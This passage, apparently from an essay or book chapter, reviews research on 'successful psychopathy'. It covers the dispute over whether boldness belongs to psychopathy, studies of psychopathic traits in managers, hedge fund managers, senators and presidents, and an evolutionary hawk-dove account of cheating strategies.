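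Findings about self-control can't show which of the two models is right, because they fit both. If good impulse control is a strength separate from psychopathy, then the offenders in Lasko and Chester's study whose impulse control improved are evidence for moderated expression. In the triarchic scheme, however, good impulse control is simply low disinhibition, so the same offenders' mix of traits has changed. Telling the models apart requires a factor that is clearly not a personality trait, such as parenting or family income. Researchers could measure children's traits before any of them had committed a crime and then see whether, among those with the same mix of traits, children with better parenting or higher family income fared better. Sellbom and colleagues' finding about income is a step in this direction, but adult income may be a result of staying out of trouble.

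### Is avoiding conviction success?

Several of these studies equate success with having no conviction. Persson and Lilienfeld (2019), in *Social status as one key indicator of successful psychopathy*, consider this a weak definition. Most crime goes undetected, and whether someone is convicted depends on where they live, what they did, their age and luck. If a man of 60 and a man of 20 have committed crimes at the same rate and neither has been convicted, the older man has avoided conviction for longer, but the definition treats them alike. By this standard, 23 of the 28 men who answered Widom's advertisement were successful, including at least 13 whom the police had arrested.

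Defining success as not being in prison is even weaker, because an imprisoned psychopath would become a successful one on the day of his release. Under this definition, Cleckley's Max would have counted as successful from the time he left the hospital until he started the bar fight.

Some researchers reject the idea of a successful psychopath. Smith and colleagues quote the objection that it is an "oxymoron", since a personality disorder by definition impairs several areas of a person's life. They answer that people with other serious conditions, such as bipolar disorder, sometimes achieve remarkable things. The objection is also mainly about terminology, because callous manipulators who flourish would still exist even if the definition of psychopathy excluded them.

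Persson and Lilienfeld propose that a successful psychopath should have strong psychopathic traits and either high social status, little or no aggressive antisocial behavior, or both. Both conditions are matters of degree, so there is no sharp line between successful and unsuccessful psychopaths. The second condition is more informative than a clean criminal record because it concerns how people behave, whether or not the police find out. However, a fraudster who ruins hundreds of pensioners without any aggression would still meet it.

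Persson and Lilienfeld gave 591 people questionnaires on social status and the three triarchic traits, which are boldness, meanness and disinhibition. Status was higher among bolder people and lower among more disinhibited people. Meanness went with poorer personality functioning but had no clear link to status.

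## The dispute over boldness

Bolder people in that survey tended to have higher status, and in the research described earlier they tended to have slightly higher IQs and better working memory. Callousness was not linked to any of these advantages. How capable psychopaths appear therefore depends heavily on whether boldness counts as part of psychopathy, which psychologists dispute.

Much of the argument concerns the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that Scott Lilienfeld and a colleague introduced in 1996. Respondents rate 187 statements from false to true. Three of the eight subscales cover social influence, fearlessness and immunity to stress. Together they form "fearless dominance", which is so close to boldness that some researchers use the terms interchangeably. Four others form "self-centered impulsivity", a mixture of meanness and disinhibition. The eighth, coldheartedness,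 covers callousness and lack of guilt. It fits neither group, and researchers often leave it out even though it is relevant to the study of uncaring minds.

### The case for including it

Lilienfeld, Patrick and colleagues (2012) argue in *The Role of Fearless Dominance in Psychopathy* that clinicians have long seen boldness in psychopaths. Cleckley wrote of the typical psychopath that "he looks like the real thing", and thought such people lacked the small signs of awkwardness common even among successful people. McCord and McCord, who otherwise stressed the lack of guilt and love, called the psychopath "almost the antithesis of neurosis". The psychologist David Lykken went further, treating fearlessness as the source of the whole condition.

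These descriptions show what clinicians meant by the word, but they are weaker evidence that the traits belong together. Lilienfeld and colleagues call them only suggestive. Cleckley was looking for people who seemed sane, so his patients' poise is unsurprising.

Patrick, Fowles and Krueger, who proposed the three-trait scheme, see boldness as a fairly benign expression of a fearless temperament. They expected the trait to be especially useful for identifying psychopathic people outside prison, including some who become leaders.

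Boldness also helps distinguish psychopathy from antisocial personality disorder. Venables, Hall and Patrick (2013) reached this conclusion in *Differentiating psychopathy from antisocial personality disorder* after testing two groups of male offenders, of 157 and 169. *Boldness explains a key difference between psychopathy and antisocial personality disorder* (2014) reports that adding boldness to men's antisocial personality scores improved predictions of their scores on Factor 1 of the PCL-R and on its interpersonal facet.

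This evidence shows that the PCL-R captures some boldness, but it is of little use for understanding uncaring people. The PCL-R's interpersonal facet includes charm and grandiosity, which the criteria for antisocial personality disorder mostly leave out, so a trait related to charm is almost certain to distinguish psychopathy from that disorder. Callousness should also help distinguish them, because the PCL-R scores it and the disorder's criteria mostly omit it.

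Lilienfeld and colleagues also point to a study of male prisoners who scored above the PCL-R cut-off for psychopathy. It found an "emotionally stable" type with little anxiety and an "aggressive" type with strong negative emotions and poor self-control. The stable men scored much higher on fearless dominance (*d* = 0.88), but some of that gap arose because the researchers had sorted the men using the same personality scales from which they estimated fearless dominance.

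A second study, of offenders with antisocial personality disorder, avoids most of this problem. The researchers did not use the social influence subscale to sort the men, yet the low-anxiety psychopathic group scored higher on it than offenders without psychopathy (*d* = 0.64). With a gap of that size, a random man from the first group would outscore a random man from the second about 67 times in 100. So some severely psychopathic men seem to be unusually bold, but the aggressive type shows that a man can reach the cut-off without being bold.

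### The case against

In *An Examination of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory's Nomological Network*, Miller and Lynam (2011) combined 61 samples to see what each half of the questionnaire correlates with. The average correlation between the two halves was only .05. The table shows some of the others.

| Correlate | Fearless dominance | Self-centered impulsivity | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
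| Neuroticism (proneness to distress) | −.50 | +.30 | −.09 |
| Extraversion | +.50 | −.11 | +.07 |
| Anxiety | −.35 | +.25 | +.02 |
| Agreeableness | −.10 | −.49 | −.50 |
| Antisocial behavior | +.12 | +.36 | +.32 |
| Aggression | −.04 | +.42 | +.33 |
| Substance use | +.07 | +.26 | +.28 |
| Antisocial personality disorder | +.07 | +.53 | +.53 |
| Total score on other psychopathy scales | +.16 | +.51 | +.51 |

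People who score high on self-centered impulsivity are more anxious than average, but people with high total scores are not. On this questionnaire, the calm that seems typical of psychopaths comes from fearless dominance, while most of the aggression and rule-breaking comes from self-centered impulsivity.

Miller and Lynam concluded that fearless dominance by itself is "stable extraversion", meaning that high scorers are sociable, assertive, cheerful and hard to upset. They compare this profile to that of happy people and people with high self-esteem. *Psychopathic boldness* (2019), a study of 591 people, supports the comparison, since boldness and self-esteem had nearly identical relations to other personality traits. Boldness was also associated with grandiose narcissism, but through narcissism's assertive and outgoing side, not its antagonistic side.

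They also reject the idea that fearless dominance measures Cleckley's "mask of sanity". Cleckley believed that the mask hid severe disturbance. Fearless dominance is almost unrelated to the more harmful traits, so most people who score high on it have no such disturbance to hide. Miller and Lynam add that the successful psychopaths whom psychologists and lawyers described in the survey mentioned earlier were immodest, devious and hard-hearted, and much meaner than typical high scorers on fearless dominance.

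Lilienfeld and colleagues reply that this reasoning is close to circular. If psychopathy must be harmful by definition, any part of it that goes with good adjustment will be ruled out. They compare psychopathy to hypomania, a state of abnormally high energy and mood. One hypomania questionnaire includes a factor about excitement overcoming fear that correlates with well-being, but few psychologists would drop the factor for that reason.

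The comparison is fair as a point about definitions, but it doesn't settle whether boldness belongs in the definition of psychopathy. That factor also correlated with hypomania symptoms, at .26. The size of the corresponding correlation for boldness depends on which psychopathy scale researchers use.

### Rival measures of psychopathy and fear

Fearless dominance correlates at .53 with the interpersonal and emotional half of one version of Hare's self-report questionnaire, in five studies with 1,274 people. Its correlations with Factor 1 of the PCL-R range from about .20 to .45, mostly near the lower end. Its correlations with the Levenson scales, another common questionnaire, are even weaker. Lilienfeld and colleagues attribute these differences to how much boldness each instrument measures. Hare's questionnaire correlates with boldness at .31, while the Levenson scales are unrelated to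 it.

If they are right, whether boldness correlates with psychopathy depends mostly on what each scale's developers already believed. Expert opinion gives some support to including boldness in psychopathy, but it doesn't settle the dispute either. When experts described a typical psychopath using general personality traits, people higher in fearless dominance resembled the description more closely, with correlations of .47 and .50 in two studies, one of which Lynam co-authored.

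Physical reactions provide evidence that does not depend on a psychopathy questionnaire. People blink harder at a sudden noise when they are frightened, and Lykken's theory implies that fearless people should show less of this effect. Miller and Lynam pooled three studies and found a correlation of −.05 between the effect and fearless dominance, which could easily be zero. Lilienfeld and colleagues added three studies that the first analysis had omitted and found a correlation of −.17 (95% CI −.24 to −.09). Boldness therefore probably involves a somewhat weaker fear response, but a correlation of −.17 accounts for only 3% of the variation.

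Showing that bold people are less fearful is also easier than showing that fearlessness leads to psychopathy. Lykken thought that a fearless child could become a hero or a psychopath, but that with typical parenting fearless children would be at higher risk of antisocial behavior than others. The near-zero correlations of boldness with aggression and antisocial personality disorder do not fit this prediction well. *Psychopathy and Pride* studied about 320 people to test whether upbringing makes the difference, and found that positive parenting did not change how psychopathic traits related to antisocial behavior. *Examining the Association between Psychopathic Traits and Fearlessness* (2024) found that among boys in maximum-security custody, those with higher psychopathy scores were not reliably more fearless.

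### Evidence on all three traits

The triarchic model divides psychopathy into boldness, meanness and disinhibition. In *An examination of the Triarchic Model of psychopathy's nomological network*, Sleep, Weiss and colleagues (2019) pooled studies of the three traits. Meanness and disinhibition were both clearly related to other psychopathy scales and to antisocial conduct. Boldness was related mainly to good adjustment, and only slightly to harmful outcomes.

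Waikel (2024), in *Validity, Stability, and Change in Psychopathic Traits in Older Adults*, used that meta-analysis and several other studies to predict the correlations in a new sample:

| Trait | Predicted correlations |
|---|---|
| Boldness | about −.50 with depression; about .10 or less with drug and alcohol abuse, crime and aggression toward a partner |
| Meanness | .30 to .40 with antisocial personality disorder and aggression toward a partner; about .15 with having been arrested |
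| Disinhibition | .30 to .40 with antisocial personality disorder, alcohol problems, arrests and aggression toward a partner |

The sample was 1,630 people from the St. Louis area, aged 55 to 64 at the start. Waikel concluded that psychopathic traits had much the same correlates in this group as in younger adults, so the pattern is not limited to the students and young offenders who take part in most of this research. The link between boldness and low depression is partly due to overlapping questions, because Waikel scored the three traits from a general personality questionnaire that also asks about sadness and self-blame. Waikel dropped three of the depression items for this reason.

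Sleep and colleagues also found that meanness and disinhibition were hard to tell apart because they had similar correlates. This overlap is a more serious problem for research on uncaring minds than the dispute over boldness, because it makes indifference harder to separate from impulsivity as the cause of harm.

*The Relation Between Psychopathy and Sexual Aggression* (2025) worked out how much boldness, meanness and disinhibition various psychopathy scales capture. The more boldness a scale captured, the more weakly its scores were related to sexual aggression. Scales with more disinhibition were more strongly related to it. So were scales with more meanness, but only when the analysis included studies of child molesters. The result for boldness could arise even if boldness doesn't make anyone less dangerous, because adding items unrelated to an outcome weakens a scale's correlation with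 it.

### Boldness in combination

The main reply is that boldness matters only together with other traits. Lilienfeld and colleagues think it produces the full picture of psychopathy when the person is also mean or disinhibited, and they never claimed that it should be harmful by itself. In *Is Psychopathy a Syndrome?*, Lilienfeld (2013) considers what it means that boldness is nearly unrelated to the other traits. One possibility is that psychopathy is a particular combination of separate traits rather than a syndrome, which is a set of features that tend to occur together.

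Traits can matter in combination even if they are unrelated. Alcohol and sleeping pills are each fairly safe for most adults in small doses, but much more dangerous together. If boldness works in a similar way, it should be associated with more antisocial behavior among people who are also selfish and impulsive.

Weiss, Crowe and colleagues (2019), in *Examining hypothesized interactive and curvilinear relations between psychopathic traits and externalizing problems*, carried out the best test of this. The team included Lilienfeld as well as Miller and Lynam, so neither side can easily dismiss the result. They used data from 1,701 people in American prisons and court-ordered drug treatment programs, who had completed the Psychopathic Personality Inventory along with interviews and questionnaires on antisocial behavior. Their estimate for antisocial behavior was

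A = −0.024 + 0.053F + 0.560S + 0.005FS

Here A is antisocial behavior, F is fearless dominance (boldness) and S is self-centered impulsivity, all measured in roughly standard deviation units with averages near zero. The last term is the interaction. One more unit of boldness adds 0.053 + 0.005S to antisocial behavior, or 0.053 for someone with average impulsivity and 0.063 for someone two units above average. The study had a 96% chance of detecting an interaction of about 0.10, which would have made the increase for the more impulsive person 0.253.

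The interactions for substance use and arrests were not reliable either. The largest was −0.089, for substance use. Impulsive offenders seemed to have slightly fewer drug and alcohol problems if they were bold, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Weiss and colleagues also checked whether boldness becomes harmful only at extreme levels and found no sign that it does.

The arrest results are much less informative than the others. The researchers followed 1,087 participants for an average of just over two years. Self-centered impulsivity, which correlated at .64 with antisocial behavior, correlated at only .04 with later arrests and at about zero with arrests for violence. If arrest records did not show the effect of a trait so strongly related to antisocial behavior, they were unlikely to show a subtle effect of boldness.

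The study also included only known offenders. If boldness helps selfish people talk their way out of trouble, the sample would have missed some of the people it helped most. The study therefore makes it unlikely that boldness adds much to the antisocial behavior of known offenders, but it is weaker evidence about people who avoid getting caught.

Weiss and colleagues report that earlier tests of such interactions had mostly negative results. In the exceptions, boldness and impulsivity together predicted dropping out of or failing treatment, sexually predatory attitudes, and predatory aggression among psychiatric inpatients. Two of these outcomes involve exploiting people, so boldness might matter more for calculated harm than for crime in general. But when researchers test many combinations, a few will look important by chance.

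As the previous section described, meanness was more strongly linked to crime in people who were also disinhibited. Interactions between psychopathic traits can therefore be detected, so the difficulty of detecting them probably doesn't fully explain the failure to find any with boldness.

A recent study seems to contradict the view that boldness is harmless. *Associations between triarchic traits and mental health symptoms* (2025) reports that bolder people had better moods and less distress, but also more substance use and antisocial behavior. Meanness predicted none of these. The analysis included all three traits together, which can change each trait's result. In the offender study, boldness had a slight negative correlation with antisocial behavior (−.08) because bolder offenders tended to be less impulsive. Holding impulsivity constant made the relation slightly positive. Bold people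 may well break rules slightly more than equally impulsive timid people.

### A style that makes harm easier

Boldness could also change how people do harm without changing how often they do it. A confident, relaxed manner might help a callous person make friends, win trust and avoid suspicion. Weiss and colleagues note that hardly anyone has tested this masking hypothesis, and that their study did not measure deception, manipulation, fraud or seduction.

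Counting offenses is a poor way to test whether boldness helps people exploit others. A timid swindler and a bold one might both attempt ten frauds a year, but the bold one might succeed in six and the timid one in two. Researchers would have to compare people who are equally mean and disinhibited but differ in boldness, and measure how many people trust them, for how long, and how much those people lose. Laboratory research on lying gives some reason to doubt that the advantage would be large, but it did not isolate boldness.

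Even if the masking hypothesis is correct, Miller and Lynam would still be right that boldness usually masks nothing, because the hypothesis is about the minority of bold people who are also callous. Boldness would then be relevant to how dangerous a psychopath is, but it would not be a sign that someone is a psychopath.

### What follows for competence

The two sides agree on most of the data. Miller and Lynam would count a trait as part of psychopathy based on its connection with harm, while Lilienfeld and colleagues also give weight to clinical tradition and to links with other psychopathy scales. The dispute is largely about how to use the word "psychopathy", but it affects how capable psychopaths appear to be.

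In the pooled research, the affective facet, which covers callousness, correlates with IQ at −.16, Factor 2 at −.09 and boldness at +.15. If these three measures overlap as much as meanness, disinhibition and boldness do, a rough calculation puts the correlation between IQ and a psychopathy score combining only the first two at about −.15, or two IQ points lower for each standard deviation increase in the score. Adding boldness as an equal third part would weaken the correlation to about −.05, or less than one point.

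Without boldness, psychopathy brings little or no advantage on the measures covered so far, and some disadvantages. With boldness, it looks closer to neutral, and some people with high scores are calm, persuasive and mentally quick. These benefits come from boldness, not from lack of concern. Meanness and boldness correlate at only about .2. If both follow a bell curve, about 24% of people who are at least one standard deviation above average in meanness are also that bold, compared with 16% of people overall. So most very callous people lack the trait that makes psychopaths look capable, and many people who have it care about others as much as anyone.

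A high total psychopathy score among successful people is hard to interpret because it could mean that callousness helped them, or only that they are confident and hard to frighten. The same caution applies to claims about psychopathic traits in American presidents, which rest largely on fearless dominance.

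## Executives, professionals and political leaders

The belief that psychopaths are common among executives owes much to a remark Robert Hare made in 2002. After he spoke to the Canadian Police Association, a journalist asked him a question, and he replied, "Not all psychopaths are in prison. Some are in the Boardroom." The international media repeated the line within days. Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010), in *Corporate Psychopathy*, call the reply casual. Eight years after it, they could still find only a few small studies and anecdotes about psychopathy in business.

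*In Search of the Psychopathic Leader* (Palmen, 2021) explains that the idea is plausible because psychopathic traits can look like the qualities companies want in a leader. For example, grandiosity can pass as self-confidence, a lack of feeling as coolness under pressure, and a lack of realistic goals as vision.

According to The Psychologist, the common claim that 3% of managers are psychopaths, compared with 1% of the public, rests on a single study. *Successful Psychopathy Predicts Variation in Ambition and Motivations for Life Success* (Wallace, Cunningham and Fido, 2026) states that 3.5% of top executives worldwide have strong psychopathic tendencies, citing a 2006 book by Babiak and Hare and the 2010 study. But the 2010 study found 3.9%, covered only people working in the United States, and included many who were not top executives. Iowa State University (2018) quotes a headline that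 put the figure for chief executives at one in five.

### Babiak's 203 managers

Paul Babiak consulted for seven companies, the smallest with 150 employees and the largest with more than 40,000. The companies had chosen 203 people for management development programs, which train employees a company considers worth investing in. Of these, 21 were chief executives, presidents or division presidents, and 51 were vice presidents. Another 45 did not supervise anyone.

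Babiak scored all 203 people on the PCL-R himself, using his notes from meeting them, watching them at work and talking to their bosses, peers and subordinates. He left out the items on revoked release and varied crimes, which didn't apply, and scaled up the scores on the other 18 to give a total out of 40.

Most of the managers had almost no psychopathic traits. Four-fifths scored between 0 and 3, and the average was 3.6, compared with about 22 for male offenders. But eight people (3.9%) reached the cut-off of 30, and one scored 34.

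Babiak and colleagues converted the managers' psychopathy scores to the 24-point scale of the screening version to compare them with the public. On average, the managers scored slightly lower than a large community sample (2.2 compared with 2.7), but a larger share of them reached the equivalent of the cut-off (3% compared with 0.2%). The 3% should apparently be 3.9%, since a score of 30 out of 40 converts to exactly 18 out of 24.

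### Good presentation, poor performance

The companies had also collected ratings of most of the participants. Between five and ten coworkers, usually chosen by the participant, rated each person's skills anonymously. In most cases, the person's boss wrote a separate performance appraisal. The ratings had the following correlations with PCL-R scores:

| Rating | Total PCL-R score | Affective facet |
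|---|---|---|
| Communication | +.33 | +.27 |
| Strategic thinking | +.30 | +.20 |
| Creativity | +.27 | +.24 |
| Leadership skills | +.04 | −.06 |
| Boss's performance appraisal | −.41 | −.40 |
| Management style | −.49 | −.48 |
| Being a team player | −.71 | −.66 |

People with more psychopathic traits seemed to be better communicators and strategists, but their bosses thought they did their jobs worse. The rating for strategic thinking covered seeing the big picture and setting long-range goals, but not whether the person reached those goals. Cleckley's patients might have earned a good rating too, because they could describe excellent plans for their lives.

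The affective facet, which covers callousness, seems to share this pattern, but the four facets overlapped heavily. When Babiak and colleagues separated them statistically, the affective facet predicted neither worse performance nor better ratings for presentation. Only the interpersonal facet predicted worse performance, and the interpersonal and antisocial facets predicted better presentation ratings. This analysis is somewhat uncertain because the traits are closely related and the sample had fewer than 150 people.

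The negative correlations may also be too strong. Babiak scored the PCL-R without using the companies' ratings, but he had talked to the participants' bosses and coworkers, the same kinds of people who supplied those ratings. A subordinate's complaint about a selfish manager could have raised the manager's PCL-R score and lowered the manager's teamwork rating. The PCL-R items also correlated with each other at .59 on average, which may mean that Babiak formed an overall impression of each person and scored the items to match.

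Psychopathy had no relation to rank (*r* = .02) or to whether a company considered someone to have high potential. Of the nine people who scored 25 or more, two (22%) were vice presidents, compared with 25% of the whole sample. The high scorers had done as well as others despite poor reviews, which Babiak and colleagues take as evidence that they could manipulate decision makers. That may be right, but the study did not measure manipulation, and the companies may have given reviews little weight when promoting anyone.

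### Why 3.9% is not a rate for executives

Babiak and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were not a random sample of executives. The seven companies had hired Babiak and agreed to give him access, and he assessed only people they had selected for development programs. The study's results on communication suggest that a charming manner might help someone get selected. If it does, psychopathic people would be more common in these programs than among managers in general.

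Even a random sample of this size would give only a rough figure. With eight cases among 203 people, the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 7.6%. That interval doesn't account for scoring errors, which matter a great deal when the result depends on eight people and one rater. If Babiak had scored four of the eight a few points too high, the correct rate would be about 2%.

WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite* describes a study of six chief executives from historic fraud cases. They scored above the population average on the PCL-R but below the threshold for psychopathy, which shows that a person can do enormous harm in business without meeting the standard definition. The executives may still have cared little about their victims, because charm and callousness alone aren't enough to reach the threshold.

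### Getting the position

Comparing people who differ in psychopathic traits is a better way to find out whether those traits help people become leaders. Landay, Harms and Credé (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, combined 92 samples and found a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. The correlation was weakly positive in men and close to zero in women. Credé told Iowa State University that there was no evidence psychopaths fill every executive suite.

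*Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, a survey of 3,387 people, shows what a weak correlation looks like and which traits contribute to it:

| Score | Leadership positions held | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Total psychopathy | +.13 | −.06 |
| Fearless dominance | +.15 | +.06 |
| Self-centered impulsivity | +.09 | −.15 |
| Coldheartedness | +.05 | −.01 |

If the most psychopathic 1% of people count as psychopaths and both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of .13 would mean that psychopaths make up about 1.7% of the tenth of people who have held the most leadership positions. That is more than their 1% share of the population but far below one in five. By the same calculation, the most coldhearted 1% of people would make up about 1.25% of that top tenth.

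Psychopathy was not associated with higher pay. People with high total scores earned slightly less, which may be because they had less education. Total psychopathy correlated at −.23 with education, and a rough calculation puts its correlation with income at about +.04 among people with the same education. The results for separate traits need some caution because the traits overlapped much more than usual in this survey. Fearless dominance and self-centered impulsivity correlated at .54, compared with an average of .05 in Miller and Lynam's review.

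Psychopathic traits therefore seem to give men, at least, a small advantage in getting leadership positions, and most of that advantage probably comes from boldness. Coldheartedness, the survey's closest measure of not caring, had almost no relation to leadership or income.

### Doing the job well

People with psychopathic tendencies are, on average, slightly less effective leaders than others. Landay and colleagues found that these tendencies had a weak negative correlation with leadership effectiveness and a moderate negative correlation with transformational leadership, which means inspiring people with a shared goal and attending to their individual needs. The second result is partly a matter of definition, since someone who lacks concern for others will rarely attend to their needs.

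Psychopathic tendencies went with slightly better effectiveness ratings in men and worse ratings in women, a difference that the average conceals. Harms called this a double standard that lets men get away with bad behavior. The data fit that explanation but can't establish it. Supervisors, peers, subordinates and the leaders themselves rated effectiveness, so the difference could reflect the raters' expectations or real differences in how the men and women behaved. Comparing objective results, such as sales or staff turnover, would help distinguish these explanations.

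Landay and colleagues also found small curved relations. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms suggest that leaders may have an optimal level of psychopathic tendencies. Too much makes people reckless and nasty, while those with too little may lack the boldness to make difficult decisions.

People with very low total psychopathy scores are low in boldness as well as meanness and disinhibition. If boldness helps and the other two traits do harm, people with moderate totals could do best because of their boldness, without any benefit from callousness. In *Can Psychopathy Be Adaptive at Work?*, employees saw bolder managers as less abusive and more inclined to serve their staff, and saw meaner and more disinhibited managers as the opposite. Bolder workers also later reported better performance, though confident people may describe their own work more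 favorably.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) covered work in general, pooling 245 samples with 43,907 people. It found that people higher in psychopathy did their jobs less well.

### Hedge funds and the Senate

In *Hedge Fund Managers With Psychopathic Tendencies Make for Worse Investors* (2017), Leanne ten Brinke, Aimee Kish and Dacher Keltner measured performance by investment returns, which are more objective than a coworker's opinion. They studied video interviews, recorded by an investment advisory firm between 2005 and 2015, in which 101 managers answered standard questions about markets and risk. They looked for nonverbal signs of psychopathy, such as erratic emotional expression, and compared them with the returns of each manager's main fund.

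Hedge fund managers earned an average return of 7.27% a year, and those high in psychopathy earned 0.88 percentage points less, according to Fortune (2017). Over ten years, $1 million earns a profit of about $1.02 million at 7.27% a year and about $860,000 at 6.39%. This gap is consistent with *Contrary to stereotypes, study of hedge fund managers finds psychopaths make poor investors* (Young, 2017), which reports that managers one standard deviation above average in psychopathy earned 15% less over ten years, and those two standard deviations above average earned 30% less.

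The managers' Machiavellianism made no measurable difference to their investors' returns, even though a calculating manipulator resembles an uncaring strategist more closely than an impulsive person does.

The study's main weakness is its measure of psychopathy. Erratic emotion on camera may reflect impulsivity or nerves more than a lack of concern for others. Poor returns could also cause it, since a manager who has just lost clients' money may well seem agitated in an interview. The study period included the financial crisis, and Young notes that the traits might help in calmer markets. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology points out that most of the managers scored low on all three dark traits. The study therefore provides little evidence about severe psychopathy.

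Ten Brinke and colleagues had used a similar method in *Virtues, Vices, and Political Influence in the U.S. Senate*. They coded the behavior of 151 senators in 502 C-SPAN videos of speeches, according to Scientific American's *Which Leads to Greater Political Power*. Senators who showed virtues such as courage and wisdom became more influential after they took on leadership roles. Those who showed signs of psychopathy did not, and by some measures they appeared to lose influence. They were also less likely to get co-sponsors for their bills.

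All the senators had already won election, so the study can't show whether psychopathic traits help people reach the Senate. It does suggest that these traits don't help once a politician needs colleagues' cooperation. But both studies inferred personality from nonverbal behavior, so they could share the same errors.

### Ratings of American presidents

The best-known evidence for the opposite view is a study of American presidents. In *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency*, Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues (2012) tested whether traits such as fearlessness and dominance had helped 42 presidents. They estimated the presidents' psychopathic traits from personality assessments by biographers and other experts. They measured performance mainly with two surveys of presidential historians, by C-SPAN in 2009 and Siena College in 2010, according to Emory Magazine's *You'd Have to Be Crazy*.

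Lilienfeld explained in Scientific American's *Seeking a Chief Exec with the Right Stuff?* that presidents with more fearless dominance got better ratings for overall performance. Historians considered them more persuasive and better at handling crises, and they also did better on several independent measures. The successful presidents mainly shared boldness, whose place in psychopathy is disputed, though Time headlined its 2012 article "Psychopathic Traits: What Successful Presidents Have in Common".

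The experts' knowledge of history may also have shaped their personality ratings. A biographer knows whether a president won his wars and got his laws passed. The same temperament may seem fearless in a president who led the country through a crisis and reckless or stubborn in one who failed. Using different experts to rate personality and performance doesn't remove this problem, because both groups know how each presidency ended.

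The study is also small. With 42 presidents, a correlation has to be larger than about .30 to be statistically reliable, so other psychopathic traits could have modest benefits or drawbacks that it didn't detect. Like the senators, the presidents had all won office, so the result is about how historians judge presidents' performance, not about who becomes president.

### A scale with success built in

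The PCL-R partly measures failure, while a newer questionnaire has the opposite problem of partly measuring success. In *The Development and Validation of the Successful Psychopathy Scale*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) started with 100 statements based on theories of psychopathy, adaptive traits and professional success. They asked 16 academic experts to judge a sample of the statements and tested the full set on about 400 people. The final scale has 54 statements in six facets: callous-unemotional traits, manipulation, confidence, decisiveness, stress immunity and social potency (skill at leading and influencing people).

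Some of the statements written for the confidence facet are about success itself, including "I am successful in life" and "I feel I have achieved a lot". In a second sample of 309 people, Wallace and colleagues compared the scale with other questionnaires and with socioeconomic status, which they had for 230 of them:

| Score | Expecting to succeed | Valuing status and wealth | Socioeconomic status |
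|---|---|---|---|
| Total | +.38 | +.41 | +.20 |
| Confidence | +.66 | +.08 | +.26 |
| Stress immunity | +.55 | +.12 | +.17 |
| Decisiveness | +.30 | +.30 | +.16 |
| Social potency | +.55 | +.28 | +.14 |
| Manipulation | +.07 | +.52 | +.10 |
| Callous-unemotional traits | −.24 | +.37 | +.08 |

The link with expecting to succeed is largely circular. People who agree that they are successful and productive will expect more success, so the correlation of .66 for confidence mostly shows that people answer similar questions in similar ways.

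The link with socioeconomic status is less circular, because status doesn't depend directly on how confident someone feels. But well-off people have more reason to say they have achieved a lot, and the confidence facet has the highest correlation with status. The callous-unemotional facet correlates with status at only .08, which could easily be due to chance. A scale made up only of callousness and manipulation, weighted equally, would correlate at about .10, which is half the full scale's correlation and no longer statistically reliable. The same people's scores on an ordinary psychopathy questionnaire correlated with status at −.03.

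Callous people in this sample valued status and wealth more than others did but were less confident of succeeding, and their actual status was about average. This pattern is hard to see in the total score, which combines callousness with traits that have little to do with it.

The scale fits the idea that successful psychopaths have a different mix of traits from unsuccessful ones, but it can't test it fairly. For a fair test, researchers would need to measure callousness, boldness and self-control without asking about achievement, and then see which combinations predict income or rank years later.

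Wallace, Cunningham and Fido's 2026 study gave a 30-item version to 224 British adults, 83% of them women, recruited through the researchers' professional networks. People with higher scores described themselves as more ambitious (*r* = .38) and placed more importance on status and wealth (*r* = .33). The second result is partly circular too, since one item on the short scale is "I am motivated by financial gains". Higher scorers also cared somewhat more about fulfillment and security, but they did not care more about family or contributing to society.

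Wallace and colleagues suggest that such people may be better than other psychopathic people at achieving their goals and holding on to what they achieve. They did not test this. They asked people about their ambitions and motives on one occasion, and many ambitious people do not achieve their goals.

### Keeping the position

Hardly any of this research follows leaders over time, so it is unclear whether psychopathic people keep their positions as long as others do. The meta-analysis by Landay and colleagues covers who becomes a leader and how well they lead. The hedge fund study covers ten years of returns, but not which managers lost their jobs.

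While Babiak and colleagues were collecting data, the companies dismissed two participants for poor performance, neither of whom had a high PCL-R score. The companies also put two high scorers on probation, one for conflict with his boss and the other for poor technical work. Both men still had their jobs at the time and had started legal action against their employers. Two cases among so few high scorers may suggest a higher risk of trouble, but they don't show how these careers ended.

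A poor leader may stay in place for some time. Senior executives often see more of a manager's presentations than of his daily treatment of staff, and people with many psychopathic traits seem to present well but treat staff badly. Credé and his colleagues told Iowa State University that people who suffer under such a boss are often reluctant to complain and find another job instead. The company then loses good employees while the manager keeps his position. If this happens often, a long career in management is weak evidence that a callous person is good at the work.

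## Evolutionary explanations of short-term behavior

Some evolutionary psychologists think the impatience that often accompanies callousness is a strategy rather than a malfunction. They argue that natural selection, which favors traits that lead to more descendants, may have favored taking what one can get now and moving on before the victims respond. This could explain behavior that seems like a mistake, such as failing parole within months or walking out of every job.

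### Cheating that pays only while it is rare

In *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy*, Mealey (1995) gave the best-known version of the argument, using "sociopath" for what most researchers call a psychopath. She argued that guilt, shame and love stop people from exploiting others even when they could get away with it. These emotions look like a disadvantage, but known cheaters soon run out of partners, so emotions that make people reliable can benefit them in the long run. Once most people are reliable, though, someone without these emotions can exploit them. As cheaters multiply, they meet each other more often and their victims grow more watchful, so cheating becomes less successful. Mealey concluded that selection would keep a small proportion of cheaters in the population.

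The hawk-dove game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith used to study contests between animals, shows how such a balance arises. Two animals compete for a prize worth 2 units of reproductive success. A hawk always fights, while a dove gives way to a hawk and shares with another dove. When two hawks meet, one wins the prize and the other suffers an injury that lowers its reproductive success by 20 units, so each gets an average of (2 − 20)/2 = −9.

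| Own behavior | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −9 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

If a share *p* of the population are hawks, a hawk's expected payoff is −9*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − 11*p*, and a dove's is 1 − *p*. When 1% are hawks, a hawk averages 1.89 and a dove 0.99, so hawks spread. When 20% are hawks, a hawk averages −0.2 and a dove 0.8, so hawks decline. The population settles at 10% hawks, where the two payoffs are equal.

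At that point hawks and doves both average 0.9, so hawks no longer have an advantage. Even if psychopathy is an adaptation of this kind, psychopathic people needn't be more successful than anyone else.

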